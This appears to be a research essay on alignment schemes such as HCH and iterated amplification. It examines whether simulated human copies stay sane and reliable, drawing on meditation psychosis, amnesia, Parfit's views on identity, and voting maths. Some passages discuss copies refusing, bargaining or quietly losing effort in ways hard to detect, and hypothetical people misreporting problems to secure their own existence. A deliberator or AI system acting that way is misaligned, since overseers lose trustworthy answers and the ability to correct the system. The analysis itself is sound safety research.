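People with psychosis lose contact with reality, for example because they have delusions or hear voices. *Adverse effects of meditation* (1992), the best-known attempt to count such cases after a retreat, followed only 27 long-term meditators for six months. Seventeen reported at least one adverse effect, and two had profound ones. Lindahl and colleagues report that one person in this study went to hospital with psychosis. One in 27 is 3.7 percent, but with so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 19 percent.

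In *I was trying to save the world*, Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 68 meditators, including the 60 from the earlier study. Thirty-three described ideas that resembled delusions, such as having special knowledge or being in danger from others. Nine of them received antipsychotic medication and four went to hospital. Milder ideas of this kind are common in the general population, with estimates ranging from 10 to 30 percent.

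One man with no history of mental illness had enjoyed three ten-day retreats before he tried harder on his fourth. Around the eighth day, he began having visions of sacrificing himself to save mankind. At first he recognised that this was "kind of crazy", but then he could no longer recognise the visions as mental images. When a recorded talk mentioned a tree, he took it as a personal instruction to go and sit under one. The ideas faded over six months without medication.

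His case is a reason to worry about relying on deliberators to monitor their own sanity. He noticed the problem early but didn't stop, and soon he could no longer notice it.

Prior psychiatric illness explains some cases but not all. *Psychosis Triggered by Intensive Meditation* (Galvao de Oliveira, 2025) describes a 31-year-old woman who became psychotic after three days of a seven-day retreat. She had recovered from a drug-induced psychosis six years earlier. But only one of the seven patients in *Meditation as a Therapy or a Threat* had a history of psychiatric illness. Among the meditators Solomonova and colleagues studied, about 30 percent of those with delusion-like ideas had a psychiatric history, almost the same share as among those without such ideas.

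Some patients in case reports might have become ill without meditating. About half of the American adults Goldberg and colleagues screened had tried meditation, so some people will by chance develop psychosis soon after meditating.

Lack of sleep is another possible cause. A case report titled *Meditation* cites two earlier Indian cases in which the doctors blamed sleep deprivation along with meditation. Sixty-two percent of the people Lindahl and colleagues interviewed reported changes in their sleep, and often they slept less or felt they needed less. Needing less sleep can also be an early sign of mania, so it is hard to tell whether sleep loss is a cause or a symptom. Either way, designers could let a deliberator sleep as long as they liked and pause the run if the deliberator suddenly stopped wanting to sleep.

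### Whether more hours mean more risk

In the survey by Schlosser and colleagues, 29.0 percent of those who had ever been on a retreat reported a particularly unpleasant experience, compared with 19.6 percent of those who hadn't. But the survey didn't ask whether the experience happened on retreat. It also found no link between these experiences and years of practice, sessions per week or usual session length, though we would expect people who looked inward more to have more trouble if doing so were dangerous in itself.

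Other results are mixed. *Unwanted effects*, a survey of 342 meditators, found more problems in longer sessions. Goldberg and colleagues found that people with more lifetime hours reported more kinds of adverse effect, but the correlation was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2 percent of the differences between people. In the randomised experiment, ten minutes led to more distressing experiences than five (odds ratio 1.42), but that comparison included people using the internet, who perhaps had more time to come across something upsetting.

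A weak link between psychological harm and lifetime hours of meditation is hard to interpret. People who have very bad experiences often quit, which makes experienced meditators look safer than they are. But more hours also give a problem more chances to occur, even if each hour is no riskier than the last. If a retreat carried a constant 1 percent risk of a breakdown each month, a person would have an 11 percent chance of one within a year and a 70 percent chance within ten years. Nobody has measured the real monthly risk, or whether it falls as people get used to life on retreat.

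Researchers have found it somewhat easier to detect which people are vulnerable than whether more meditation does more harm. Goldberg and colleagues found more adverse effects among people with difficult childhoods, and Beloborodova and colleagues found more among people who were already depressed, anxious or lonely. Simonsson and colleagues built a statistical model to predict who would become distressed. Given one person who became distressed and one who didn't, the model would correctly identify the distressed person about 73 percent of the time. This is too unreliable for choosing the only person whose judgment will count, but designers could also send their candidate on several long retreats and observe how they respond.

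### Observing thoughts and arguing with them

Meditators usually try to observe their thoughts, while deliberators have to argue with theirs. Arguing may be safer, because it gives people a task. But some meditation resembles philosophy, such as insight meditation, in which people examine whether the self is as permanent and separate as it seems. Schlosser and colleagues found unpleasant experiences in 29.6 percent of people who practised only methods of this kind, compared with 20.3 percent of those who practised only other methods. People who were already troubled may have been more drawn to these methods. Still, someone who spent months questioning their own existence through argument might have similar experiences.

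Deliberators and meditators on retreat both leave their ordinary work and most of the people they know. The people Lindahl and colleagues interviewed often blamed the silence and isolation of retreats for their difficulties. Some recovered with the help of exercise, more sleep or supportive relationships. The designer of a long deliberation could provide for all three from the start.

A supervisor might not be enough to prevent harm. Three-quarters of those interviewees were working with a teacher when their difficulties began. Solomonova and colleagues describe a woman who became frightened on a retreat and asked her teacher whether she was going crazy. He told her to keep meditating, and she was in hospital within days of going home. Three weeks later she started meditating again, and the paranoia returned after about three days. A supervisor who was a copy of the deliberator might be just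 as reluctant to stop the deliberation.

Going home can also correct a mistake. Another meditator became certain during a retreat of exactly what to do at work, but the plan seemed absurd as soon as the retreat ended. A person in one long run of deliberation never goes home, so they could build on such an idea for decades. The designers could require them to spend several months living an ordinary life, with a job and friends outside the deliberation, before any conclusion became final.

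## Knowing that one is a short-lived copy

A copy in HCH never returns to ordinary life, and it might realise this within minutes of starting. We don't know how people would react, because nobody has been in this position. Some philosophers think a copy would have little to fear as long as someone very like it lives on. But a copy could accept their arguments and still be frightened, and even a calm copy might have its own reasons to give a misleading answer.

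### What a copy could work out

Since Christiano defined HCH in terms of a person who has the question-answering machine, each copy has the memories of someone sitting in front of one. It may remember eating breakfast, signing a consent form and walking into the room, just as the original does. One reader asked whether a copy would know which level of the tree it was on. It could if, as Vaniver suggested, copies passed down the number of times they had divided the question, or the whole chain of questions so far. Vaniver's aim was to stop copies from looping, but every copy would also learn from this information that it was a copy.

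Without a label, a copy would have to estimate its position. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines a villain in a base on the moon who learns that someone has created a duplicate of him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it exactly as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is the original. If we apply the same principle to the ten-level tree, then before reading the question, each person in it should estimate the chance of being the original as

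1 / 1,111,111,111 ≈ 0.0000000009.

They should also expect, with 90 percent probability, to be on the bottom level.

The question they are given is further evidence about whether they are a copy. "Prove lemma B" sounds like a job for a copy, while "What should the AI do with the world?" sounds like a job for the original. But there are so many copies that even if a question were a million times more likely to go to the original than to a randomly chosen copy, the odds against being the original would still be about 1,111 to one.

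Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that Elga's reasoning for his principle is circular, because one of his thought experiments relies on a claim that is justified only if the principle is true. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse risk, where we know the odds, with uncertainty, where we don't. A copy that agreed with these critics might refuse to give a precise probability that it was the original, but it would have no new reason to think that it was.

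### Simulated copies, real people and deceived copies

The person's beliefs about their situation depend on how the designers build the system. If the designers simulate the copies, each copy is someone whose experience ends at the node's time limit.

If developers train a model on real people's answers, as in iterated amplification, no human has to live with knowing that they are a short-lived copy. The people who provide the answers go home afterwards and remember the work the next day. A model that imitated them well would answer like someone who expected to go home, whatever we think about the model's identity.

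The designers could also lie to the copies, telling each one that it was the original and that this was an ordinary afternoon of research. The lie would be hard to keep up, because a copy has to understand the machine to use it well, and anyone who understands the machine can do the calculation above. A copy that saw through the lie would have good reason to doubt whatever else the designers had told it. If a copy believed the lie, it might get some answers wrong, such as any that depended on the date.

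The emulated people in Hanson's imagined future have a more honest arrangement, in which they agree in advance to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality. Hanson expects this to make them especially loyal and reliable in unusual situations, because they will suspect a test. This makes sense for a worker with a career or reputation to protect, but a copy that will end in two hours whatever it does has less to gain by passing.

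### Answers from someone outside the real world

People who knew they weren't in the real world might answer differently, even if knowing it didn't upset them. Christiano later tried to avoid this problem in another version of indirect normativity, part of an Alignment Research Center report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. He worried that hypothetical people in circumstances very unlike ours might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. In the new version, the AI would predict what people in the real world, under its protection, would say about their own future. Ideally, none of them would realise that they were there to define the AI's goals.

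In the discussion under the report, a commenter asked how anyone would get useful advice from a future person who was busy with their own life. The obvious way is to copy them into a virtual environment and explain the problem, but the copy would then know it wasn't in the real world. Christiano replied that he would ask people only what they wanted for their own future, not to evaluate a very different world.

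Christiano didn't think the strongest form of this could work. If the people in one possible future realise that something in their past went badly wrong, they may prefer to say that everything is fine, because if they report the problem, the AI will choose a different future and they will never exist. People might also look for signs that a possible future was theirs and favour it for that reason. He thought many other ways of defining values had even worse versions of this problem.

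A copy in HCH can't save itself by lying, because it ends when it answers or when its time runs out. It can still have a personal interest in the answer. If the question is whether simulated people have rights, or whether the AI should keep them running, the copy is judging a question that affects beings like itself. This might bias it, though it might also notice something the original would find convenient to ignore.

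### Death or a forgotten afternoon

Whether a copy has anything to fear depends partly on whether its ending is more like dying or more like forgetting an afternoon. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the best-known argument for comparing it to forgetting. He imagined that a machine scans him and builds an exact replica on Mars. The scanner also damages his heart, so he will die within days, while the replica continues his life from the moment of the scan. Parfit argued roughly as follows:

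1. What matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning the memories, intentions and character that connect a person with someone who exists later.
2. Certain sleeping pills leave a person awake for an hour but erase the second half of it. The person who wakes up the next morning continues from a point before that half-hour.
3. Spending half an hour in this state is nothing like dying.
4. The man with the damaged heart is in much the same position, except that his life briefly overlaps with his replica's.
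5. A brief overlap can't matter much, so his relation to the replica contains almost everything that matters in ordinary survival.

Parfit had taken such pills himself. In *Personal identity and division*, Speaks (2018) spells out the third step, which is that people don't find the idea of taking the pill terrifying and would think it only a little better to remember the lost half-hour.

To support the fifth step, Parfit imagined dividing his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam. Each half tries a different calculation, unaware of the other's thoughts, and afterwards he reunites them and remembers doing both. He thought it implausible that two new people had lived for ten minutes and then died. Copies in HCH also work separately on parts of a problem, but nobody reunites them, so nobody remembers what they thought.

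Parfit accepted that a long overlap would make a difference. He thought that if the replica had already lived its own life for 40 years, his relation to it would be much worse than ordinary survival, though better than death. Two hours is far closer to the ten minutes he was willing to ignore, so on his view a short node time limit makes ending a copy less bad.

But the comparison with the pill works only if someone wakes up in the morning. A copy can regard the original's life as a continuation of its own if the original takes the answer home and lives for another 40 years. If the tree contains only copies, they all start from the same saved state and stop within two hours, so nobody has a longer future. Designers who wanted to comfort a copy with Parfit's argument would therefore need to keep the original alive, or restart the person afterwards and let them live.

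Philosophers also dispute the argument itself. *Fission, sameness, and survival* points out that Parfit's kind of continuity holds between separate branches as well as along a single one. A copy would then survive in another copy working beside it, which isn't what people ordinarily mean by survival. The paper still treats the argument as significant and attributes this problem to the terminology used in it.

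Parfit was writing about what it is rational to care about, and he admitted that his view is especially hard to believe in this case. Before the scan, he could look forward to the replica's 40 years on Mars. Afterwards, he would have to direct his concern back to the scan and then forward along a life he would never experience. A copy in HCH begins its run after the scan, so it is always in the second, harder position.

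Someone might accept the argument and still be afraid. Gleiser (2015) recounts that the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth asked whether you would be comfortable dying, with a gun pointed at your head, because an identical copy of you would live on. Most people would push the gun away or hide, an instinct that Hayworth attributes to evolution. A gun is a harsher test than a simulation that stops painlessly, but a copy would have the same instinct.

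### Hanson's spurs

Hanson predicts that emulated people would get used to knowing they are short-lived copies. In the society he describes, most of the work is done by copies called spurs, which start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close. Many of their tasks take only an hour. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though nobody learns from the work they do. Hanson expects emulated people to see the end of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

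This is a forecast with no direct evidence behind it. It also concerns people who have lived among spurs all their lives, while the person in HCH would probably come from a world like ours. Commenters on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, disagreed about it. One thought that destroying two hours of someone's memories obviously isn't murder. Another replied that these two hours are unusual, because the copy spends them knowing that the original means to destroy whatever is unique to it. The copy might come to see the original as an enemy.

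The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different problem at Econlib (2016). Hanson often reasons that emulated people will behave as humans typically do, but he also says employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't mostly pick the most "robot-like" people.

HCH's designers would also be tempted to choose someone who was untroubled by the thought of ending, and such people probably exist. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, half of the respondents weren't bothered at all by a scenario that involved creating and deleting minds on a large scale. But people interested in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) are an unusual group, and the question wasn't about their own deletion. Someone who isn't troubled by their own ending might also care less about other people's deaths. That would be a serious fault in a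 person whose values an AI was going to follow, and the designers would need to check for it separately.

### People who can't remember

People with amnesia also can't remember what they were doing a short time ago. In transient global amnesia, a person suddenly stops forming lasting memories, usually for six to eight hours and at most for a day. According to the *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*, patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. They know who they are and can still cook or drive, but they seem perplexed and troubled and keep asking about the time and their situation. *Transient Global Amnesia Associated with an Acute Infarction at the Cingulate Gyrus* also describes patients who remain self-aware but repeatedly ask the same question.

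These patients react in much the same way each time they face the same situation because they can't remember the last explanation. Copies in HCH might be just as consistent. If the person panicked on first learning that they were a copy, a reset would end that panic, and the next run would begin with it again.

However, a copy lacks one of the main causes of the patients' distress. The guideline attributes some of their perplexity to being unable to reconstruct the preceding hours or days. A copy remembers its life up to the saved state and everything since it started, so its memory has no gap. If someone explains the situation in the first five minutes, the copy will still remember it an hour later.

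The patients' temperament may also contribute. *Stress-related factors in the emergence of transient global amnesia with hippocampal lesions* cites a large series in which about a third had a personality disorder, an anxious and depressive profile, or emotional instability. Not every patient is distressed. The woman described in *Transient Global Amnesia in a 60-year-old female with Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* told her husband that she wasn't anxious about her memory loss, though she had been confused for two days, longer than usual for this condition.

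Clive Wearing, a British musician, has far more severe and permanent amnesia. A brain infection in 1985 left him unable to remember anything for more than about half a minute. For years he kept a diary in which he wrote, often several times an hour, that he was now truly awake for the first time. He recognised his handwriting in the earlier entries but insisted they were wrong, and crossed many of them out.

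Wearing's diary suggests that written notes may not reassure someone who can't remember writing them. But his infection had badly damaged his brain, and he couldn't keep an explanation in mind long enough to use it. A healthy copy could understand that another copy had written a note, and why it had no memory of the note itself.

Light sedation during a medical procedure may be a closer comparison. Patients often talk to the staff and remember nothing afterwards, and many agree to this beforehand without much worry. But the drugs also calm them, and they expect to wake up. Amnesia gives us some reason to expect that an unbriefed copy would be confused, but we can infer very little from it about how a well-briefed copy would feel about ending.

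### Refusing, bargaining and leaving notes

Novelists have been more pessimistic. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a man's copy wakes up, wants to end the simulation, and finds that the original has removed the way out. In qntm's short story "Lena" (2021), people all over the world run a brain scan of one man as cheap labour, and have standard procedures for making him cooperate. The stories suggest that copies would despair or refuse to work, but they aren't evidence for it.

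A copy might also **stop caring** about the question. Nobody will thank it for good work, and it will never live in the world its answer helps create. But people often work hard for a future they won't see, especially for their children. A copy might do the same if its original has a family outside, which is another reason to keep the original alive.

A copy that wants to continue could bargain, for example by offering a careful answer in exchange for more time. The copy above it may have no power to agree, but would readily understand the request because it will soon end too. Copies that sympathize with each other could spread the idea of bargaining through the tree.

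Or it could **write to the others**. Parfit noted that someone who has taken the sleeping pill can't make a decision and expect to act on it the next day, but has to write to their later self as they would to another person. He once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it. A copy could likewise use its answer to pass on a useful method or to urge other copies to refuse.

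The designers could limit what copies say to each other. Hanson describes a "safe" that holds two short-lived copies and releases only one bit of information, such as a yes or no. That limit would keep a copy from sending a plea, but it would also keep it from sending the proof of a lemma, so HCH would need longer messages for much of its work.

Copies might be able to act together without exchanging messages. Because they all started with the same mind, a copy that finds a convincing reason to refuse can expect many others to find it too. A single worker who walks out may achieve nothing, but a copy that decides to refuse has good evidence that a large part of the tree is refusing as well. Refusal on that scale would be easy to notice, while a quiet loss of effort would be much harder to detect.

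### Consent and rehearsal

The designers should ask the person's permission before copying them. De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* describes a survey in which 58 percent of respondents found it acceptable to digitally recreate a dead person who had agreed beforehand, and 3 percent found it acceptable if the person had refused. Even with consent, around 40 percent didn't accept any kind of digital resurrection, and 59 percent rejected it for themselves. The survey didn't cover short-lived copies, which people might find more or less acceptable.

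Consent should also make a copy less resentful, since it remembers agreeing. As one commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out, nobody will volunteer unless they accept what may or may not be death, and a short-lived copy has little time to change its mind. But the person agrees while they still have years ahead of them, and Parfit's example suggests that the same arrangement looks worse after the scan. Another commenter thought the original could ask the copy in about ten seconds, and that anyone unwilling to ask must be afraid of the answer.

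The designers could begin every run by telling the copy what it is and how long it has, and then let it decline to work. Because the copies are so similar, the first few runs would show whether most of them were likely to agree. If those copies declined, the designers would have to stop, but they would already have created several people who didn't want to be there.

Rehearsal could make the situation less shocking. The person might spend many afternoons in the same room, answering questions under the same time limit and practising what to do if they felt afraid. With medical supervision, they might also take a drug that erased their memory of an afternoon, then read the notes they had made. They could read what earlier copies wrote at the end of their runs, as Hanson's emulated people learn about their future by watching older copies in the same jobs.

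They can't rehearse the ending, however, because every practice session ends with them going home. A copy might feel calm because it remembers having gone home 50 times. The designers would have to tell it plainly that it won't go home this time, or the rehearsals would become another form of deception.

### Whether anyone should run the copies

Running the copies might be wrong even if every one of them agreed, felt calm and worked well. In a second Econlib post, Caplan observed that Hanson's whole analysis assumes emulated people are just as human as anyone else. If that is true, a ten-level tree creates more than a billion people and ends each of them within two hours.

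A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that if a copy asks to go on living, we have to let it, because the only alternatives are to make murder legal or to give artificial people fewer rights than biological ones. A defender of the practice replied that if all the branches count as one person, ending a branch kills nobody as long as at least one survives. Like the comparison with the sleeping pill, this reply fails if the last copy ends too. It also doesn't explain why a copy that wants to live should have to accept another copy's survival as a substitute.

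Even if only one copy in a thousand wanted to continue, one tree would contain about 1.1 million such copies. The designers could save them and run them again later, perhaps slowly, which Hanson expects to be very cheap. They would then owe each of them a future, and would have to decide what kind of life to offer a million versions of the same person.

The objection is weaker if nobody runs the tree. If the AI only reasons about what the copies would conclude, as in the 2012 proposal, there may be no one to harm. But accurate predictions might require more detailed simulations, and we don't know how detailed a simulation can become before it has experiences. Training a model on people who go home afterward avoids this problem for those people.

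## How rare breakdowns add up over millions of runs

Someone can stay sane for a whole lifetime and still not be stable enough for idealized deliberation, because a very long run or a very large tree gives rare breakdowns many more chances to occur. If the ordinary rate of psychosis applied, a person would have about a 23 percent chance of becoming psychotic in 1,000 years of deliberation. Copies can check one another's work, which would remove almost all random failures but do little about failures with a shared cause. Those are a serious risk when every copy starts with the same mind.

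### The risk in one very long run

The simplest model assumes that the risk of a breakdown, or hazard, is the same every year. If the hazard is h, the chance of getting through T years without a breakdown is

e^(−hT)

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) used this model to explain why AI agents fail more often at longer tasks. The model assumes that the risk of failure doesn't depend on how much time has passed, so someone who has stayed well for 900 years is just as likely to break down in the next year as someone who has just started.

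Psychosis is a useful example because researchers have counted new cases in many countries. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined 44 estimates of how often people between 18 and 64 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. The pooled rate was 26.6 per 100,000 people per year (confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, a person would have an even chance of developing a psychotic disorder within about 2,600 years.

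The table applies this rate and three others from the same review to longer periods. The last column covers the 253,500 years of thinking in the ten-level tree.

| New cases per 100,000 people per year | Risk over 1,000 years | Risk over 10,000 years | Expected cases in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (ages 60–64 in one large study) | 5% | 42% | 14 |
| 26.6 (pooled rate) | 23% | 93% | 67 |
| 44.2 (ages 18–24 in the same large study) | 36% | 99% | 112 |
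| 90.0 (highest estimate, from the US) | 59% | over 99.9% | 228 |

### Why the ordinary rate may be wrong

An average can hide large differences between people. Suppose 1 percent of people have a 2.66 percent risk of psychosis every year and everyone else has none. The average is still 26.6 per 100,000 at the start, but a randomly chosen person has only a 1 percent chance of becoming psychotic in 10,000 years, instead of 93 percent.

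The rate may be lower among older people because each person's risk falls with age, or because the most vulnerable fell ill when they were young. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the same ambiguity arises in research on AI agents. Ord had concluded by 2026 that the agents' hazard falls as a task goes on, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, could produce the same data. Running an agent on the same task several times can help distinguish the two explanations.

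Identical twins are a rough substitute for running the same human life twice. *Heritability of Schizophrenia and Schizophrenia Spectrum* (2018) covers 31,524 pairs of Danish twins. When one identical twin had schizophrenia, the other had it 33 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for fraternal twins. The risk therefore varies greatly from person to person, and designers could probably lower it a lot by choosing an older person with no family history of psychosis. They couldn't remove it, because most identical twins of people with schizophrenia didn't have the illness, so genes alone don't decide who gets it.

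The ordinary rate could also be too low. It leaves out severe depression and every other kind of breakdown, and it comes from people who weren't living alone in a simulation. Many studies counted only people who went to a health service. For one large group of psychotic disorders, Jongsma and colleagues found that population registers gave nearly ten times the rate of such studies, though the estimate was very imprecise (confidence interval 2.7 to 31.8). The rate also covers whole years, including sleep, while copies in the tree are always awake. If risk builds up only while people are awake, and they are awake 16 hours a day, the expected number of cases in the tree rises from 67 to 101.

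For two-hour runs, though, the figure is probably much too high, because psychosis rarely develops that fast. In *Associations between rural/urban status, duration of untreated psychosis and mode of onset*, Kaminska, Hodgekins and colleagues (2024) studied 155 people in the east of England who had a first episode. Symptoms developed within a month in 35.5 percent, over one to six months in 23.2 percent, and over more than six months in 41.3 percent. A healthy copy would nearly always reach its time limit before psychosis developed. But if a slow illness had already begun, unnoticed, when the designers saved the person's state, every copy would start with it.

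### Having copies check one another

Besides becoming psychotic, a copy could panic, stop trying, or turn against the people it is meant to help. In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which combines several copies of an agent that usually works into a system that fails less often.

One explanation of the idea uses an imaginary person called Kim, who must go 10,000 years without stealing just for fun. Kim is very unlikely to do this, but every year there is a small chance that their motives change. If that chance is one in 10,000, Kim has only a 37 percent chance of completing the task. Now suppose two more copies of Kim join them each year, and Kim can steal only if at least two of the three approve. If each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others, exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three fail with probability p³. The chance of a bad majority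 is the sum:

3p² − 2p³

For Kim, the chance of a theft is about three in 100 million each year, and the chance of at least one over the 10,000 years falls from 63 percent to 0.03 percent.

The copies have to be fresh, however, because someone whose motives have changed will probably keep the new motives. If the same three Kims lived through all 10,000 years, each would have a 63 percent chance of changing by the end. The chance that at least two had changed would be 69 percent, which is worse than relying on one Kim. Many short runs have an advantage here because every copy is fresh.

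In a tree of 1,111,111,111 nodes, a failure rate of one in a million would lead to about 1,111 failures. If three independent copies worked on every question and the majority decided, the expected number of failures would fall to about 0.003, or about one in every 300 trees.

Keeping the three copies independent could take far more work. If each gets its own answers from its own branch of the tree, every node above the bottom level has 30 copies working for it instead of ten, and the tree grows to about 20 trillion nodes, some 18,000 times as many. If the three shared the same answers from below, the work would only triple, but one misleading answer could then fool all of them.

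Christiano's version is more complicated than a simple vote, because hard questions can have many good answers. Three copies talk, each proposes an answer, and they vote on which proposals they approve of. If each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, the three will usually propose different answers. If they can't tell good answers from bad, the failure rate stays at 1 percent. The discussion also takes up part of their limited time.

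Voting can work extremely well under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve a puzzle that takes more than a million moves. For each move, they collected answers until one was ahead by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one tempting mistake, the wrong answer wins with probability

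1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

If each vote is 99 percent accurate, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34 percent chance of getting through a million moves without a mistake, and requiring a lead of four gives about a 99 percent chance. But each move had one correct answer, and the researchers had divided the puzzle into steps small enough that the models would usually get them right. Moral questions may be harder to divide into such steps.

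### Why copies fail together

A simulation normally produces the same output from the same starting state and input. Three simulated copies who read the same question in the same words would therefore think the same thoughts and vote the same way. Designers could add small random variations, like the noise in a living brain, but this would help only with failures that depend on the noise.

Even a small share of correlated failures undoes most of the benefit. If 1 percent of the failures in the tree strike all three copies at once, the expected number that remain is

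1,111,111,111 × 0.000001 × 0.01 ≈ 11.

This is more than 3,000 times the number if the copies were fully independent. Asking 100 copies instead of three wouldn't help if the same cause affected them all.

The expected number of failures can also be misleading. Without voting, if failures are independent, nearly every tree has about 1,111 failures. If every failure comes from a hidden fault in the saved state, 999,999 trees in a million have none and the remaining one has more than a billion. The average is the same in both cases, but testing a few thousand copies would probably miss independent failures, while in a bad tree it would almost certainly reveal a fault in the saved state.

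Repeated runs of one AI model resemble copies of one person, because they share everything except some randomness. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which models predicted how people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 percent of the voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the group it predicted worst. If the average correlation between votes is ρ, then n votes are worth roughly as much as

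n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) gives an example in which a correlation of just 0.1 makes 1,000 voters worth about ten. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, the correlation was 0.96, so three votes were worth 1.03.

Voting can even make matters worse. If a question misleads the person 60 percent of the time, a majority of three independent copies gets it wrong about 65 percent of the time. A message designed to break this particular person will probably break all three copies.

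### Making the copies less alike

Designers could vary the wording of a question, which should help when an accidental feature of the phrasing causes the failure. But in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), telling different runs of an AI model to use different strategies for competition mathematics didn't improve the results of voting. People may benefit more, since some experiments have found that a person's second guess adds more to the first when they base it on different assumptions.

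Varying the person's state would mean saving them in several different weeks, so that one bad mood or bad night didn't affect every copy. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses by visitors to Dutch casinos about how many objects were in a large container. The correlation between a person's two guesses was above 0.8 when they were made at the same time and about 0.5 when they were made several weeks apart. Averaging the two guesses reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent when they were made at the same time and by about 30 percent when they were more than five weeks apart. People chose when to guess, so the delay may not have caused all the difference, and an earlier replication found no benefit from waiting.

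Using a different person helped much more. The average of many guesses from one person was barely better than the average of two guesses from different people, because each person kept making much the same mistake. A tree with several people would lose the simplicity of HCH, and its designers would have to decide whose values counted when the people disagreed.

Different people can still share a mistake. In 2015 the casino visitors' combined guess was 86 percent too high. AI models share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5 percent.

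### Which failures reach the top

A failed node does harm only if its answer misleads its parent, the copy that asked the question. About 1,000 of the 1,111 expected failures would be on the bottom level, where nine parents stand between each failure and the final answer. If a wrong answer from one node makes its parent's answer wrong with probability m, the expected number of failures that reach the top is roughly

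p × [1 + 10m + (10m)² + … + (10m)⁹]

where p is still one in a million. If parents never catch a mistake, all 1,111 get through. If they catch half, the number falls to 2.4, and if they catch four out of five, it falls to 0.001. Ordinary checking by parents could therefore do as much as voting, without tripling the size of the tree.

This calculation assumes that each parent has a new chance to notice the mistake. But the parents are all the same person, so all nine may miss a mistake that fits that person's prejudices.

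A parent would easily catch a copy that wrote nonsense, and could check a short proof line by line. A fluent moral judgment, or a report that a long search had found nothing, would be harder to check because the parent would have to redo the work. The number of answers that a parent depends on also matters, since one bad estimate among ten may barely change an average, but one false lemma can ruin a proof. If the parent asks three copies and they disagree, it can read their reasoning to find where they diverged. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that this kind of checking works better than counting votes when the reasoners are AI models.

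The top node has no parent. It would fail in only one tree in a million, but nobody inside the tree could correct it.

A tree could also go wrong without any node breaking down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, imagines people who each work for a day and pass messages along, with nobody understanding the whole. They could all be sane and well-meaning and still carry out a harmful plan, much as someone could answer questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding a word. Christiano accepted the difficulty, but replied that such a plan would have to come from some specific process inside the tree, and he hoped to keep such processes out. If he failed, voting wouldn't help, because each copy would be answering its own question reasonably.

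## Whether a two-hour limit solves the problem

A two-hour limit would end each copy long before isolation could make it ill or its values could change much. It would do little about failures that develop within minutes, or about faults already present in the saved state. It would also make difficult subjects very hard to learn. Copies can make up for this by leaving notes for one another, but then mistakes and shifts of opinion can build up in the notes even if every copy stays sane.

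Researchers chose short limits mainly because iterated amplification needs many examples of a person at work, and short examples take less time to collect. As Eliezer Yudkowsky understood the plan in 2018, each person could work for only a day because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. A million two-hour examples would take 1,000 people about a year of full-time work, while a million 40-hour examples would take 20,000 people the same time. Any benefit to the person's sanity is a side effect, so there is no reason to expect two hours to be the best length for protecting it.

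### Two hours in one node

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, describes a system of workers who have 15 minutes each. A two-hour copy could work in much the same way. Suppose a copy somewhere in the tree asks whether people who could live for 500 years would still want children. The copy that receives this question goes through five steps:

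1. **It starts.** The simulation loads the saved state, say from a Tuesday morning after a good night's sleep.
2. **It reads.** It sees the question, any notes that came with it, and space for subquestions and a reply. It can't see the rest of the tree, so it may not know why anyone wants the answer.
3. **It works.** It might ask other copies how birth rates have changed as people have lived longer. The simulation pauses it until they reply, so their answers seem to arrive at once.
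4. **It replies.** After an hour and 50 minutes, it writes three paragraphs and adds how confident it is.
5. **It ends.** The simulation deletes everything the copy didn't write down, such as a hunch it couldn't defend or a suspicion that one of the answers it received was careless.

The copy above sees only the three paragraphs, unless the designers also keep the working notes.

Real people are harder to pause. Ought considered stopping the clock while a worker waited for answers, but this would give the worker extra time to think. It preferred to hand the unfinished work to someone else when the answers arrived. The new worker wouldn't know what the first had been thinking, but Ought thought this was probably acceptable if workers could leave notes. A test with real people may therefore involve several people working on a single node.

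### What the limit removes

| Failure | Effect of a two-hour limit | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mental fatigue | Shortens it | Attention and effort can slip within half an hour |
| Standards that slide over thousands of decisions | Removes it | A copy may still hurry |
| Isolation, boredom and a life of centuries | Removes it | A single question can still be dull |
| Opinions that harden through thinking | Leaves it untouched | A minute or two of thought can be enough |
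| Value change over years | Removes it within each copy | Values can still shift through notes |
| Distress from philosophical questions | Shortens it | A copy may answer before it recovers |
| Harm from intensive introspection | Mostly removes it | The known breakdowns on retreats took days, but fear can come sooner |
| Knowing that one is a short-lived copy | Causes it | Every copy faces it afresh |
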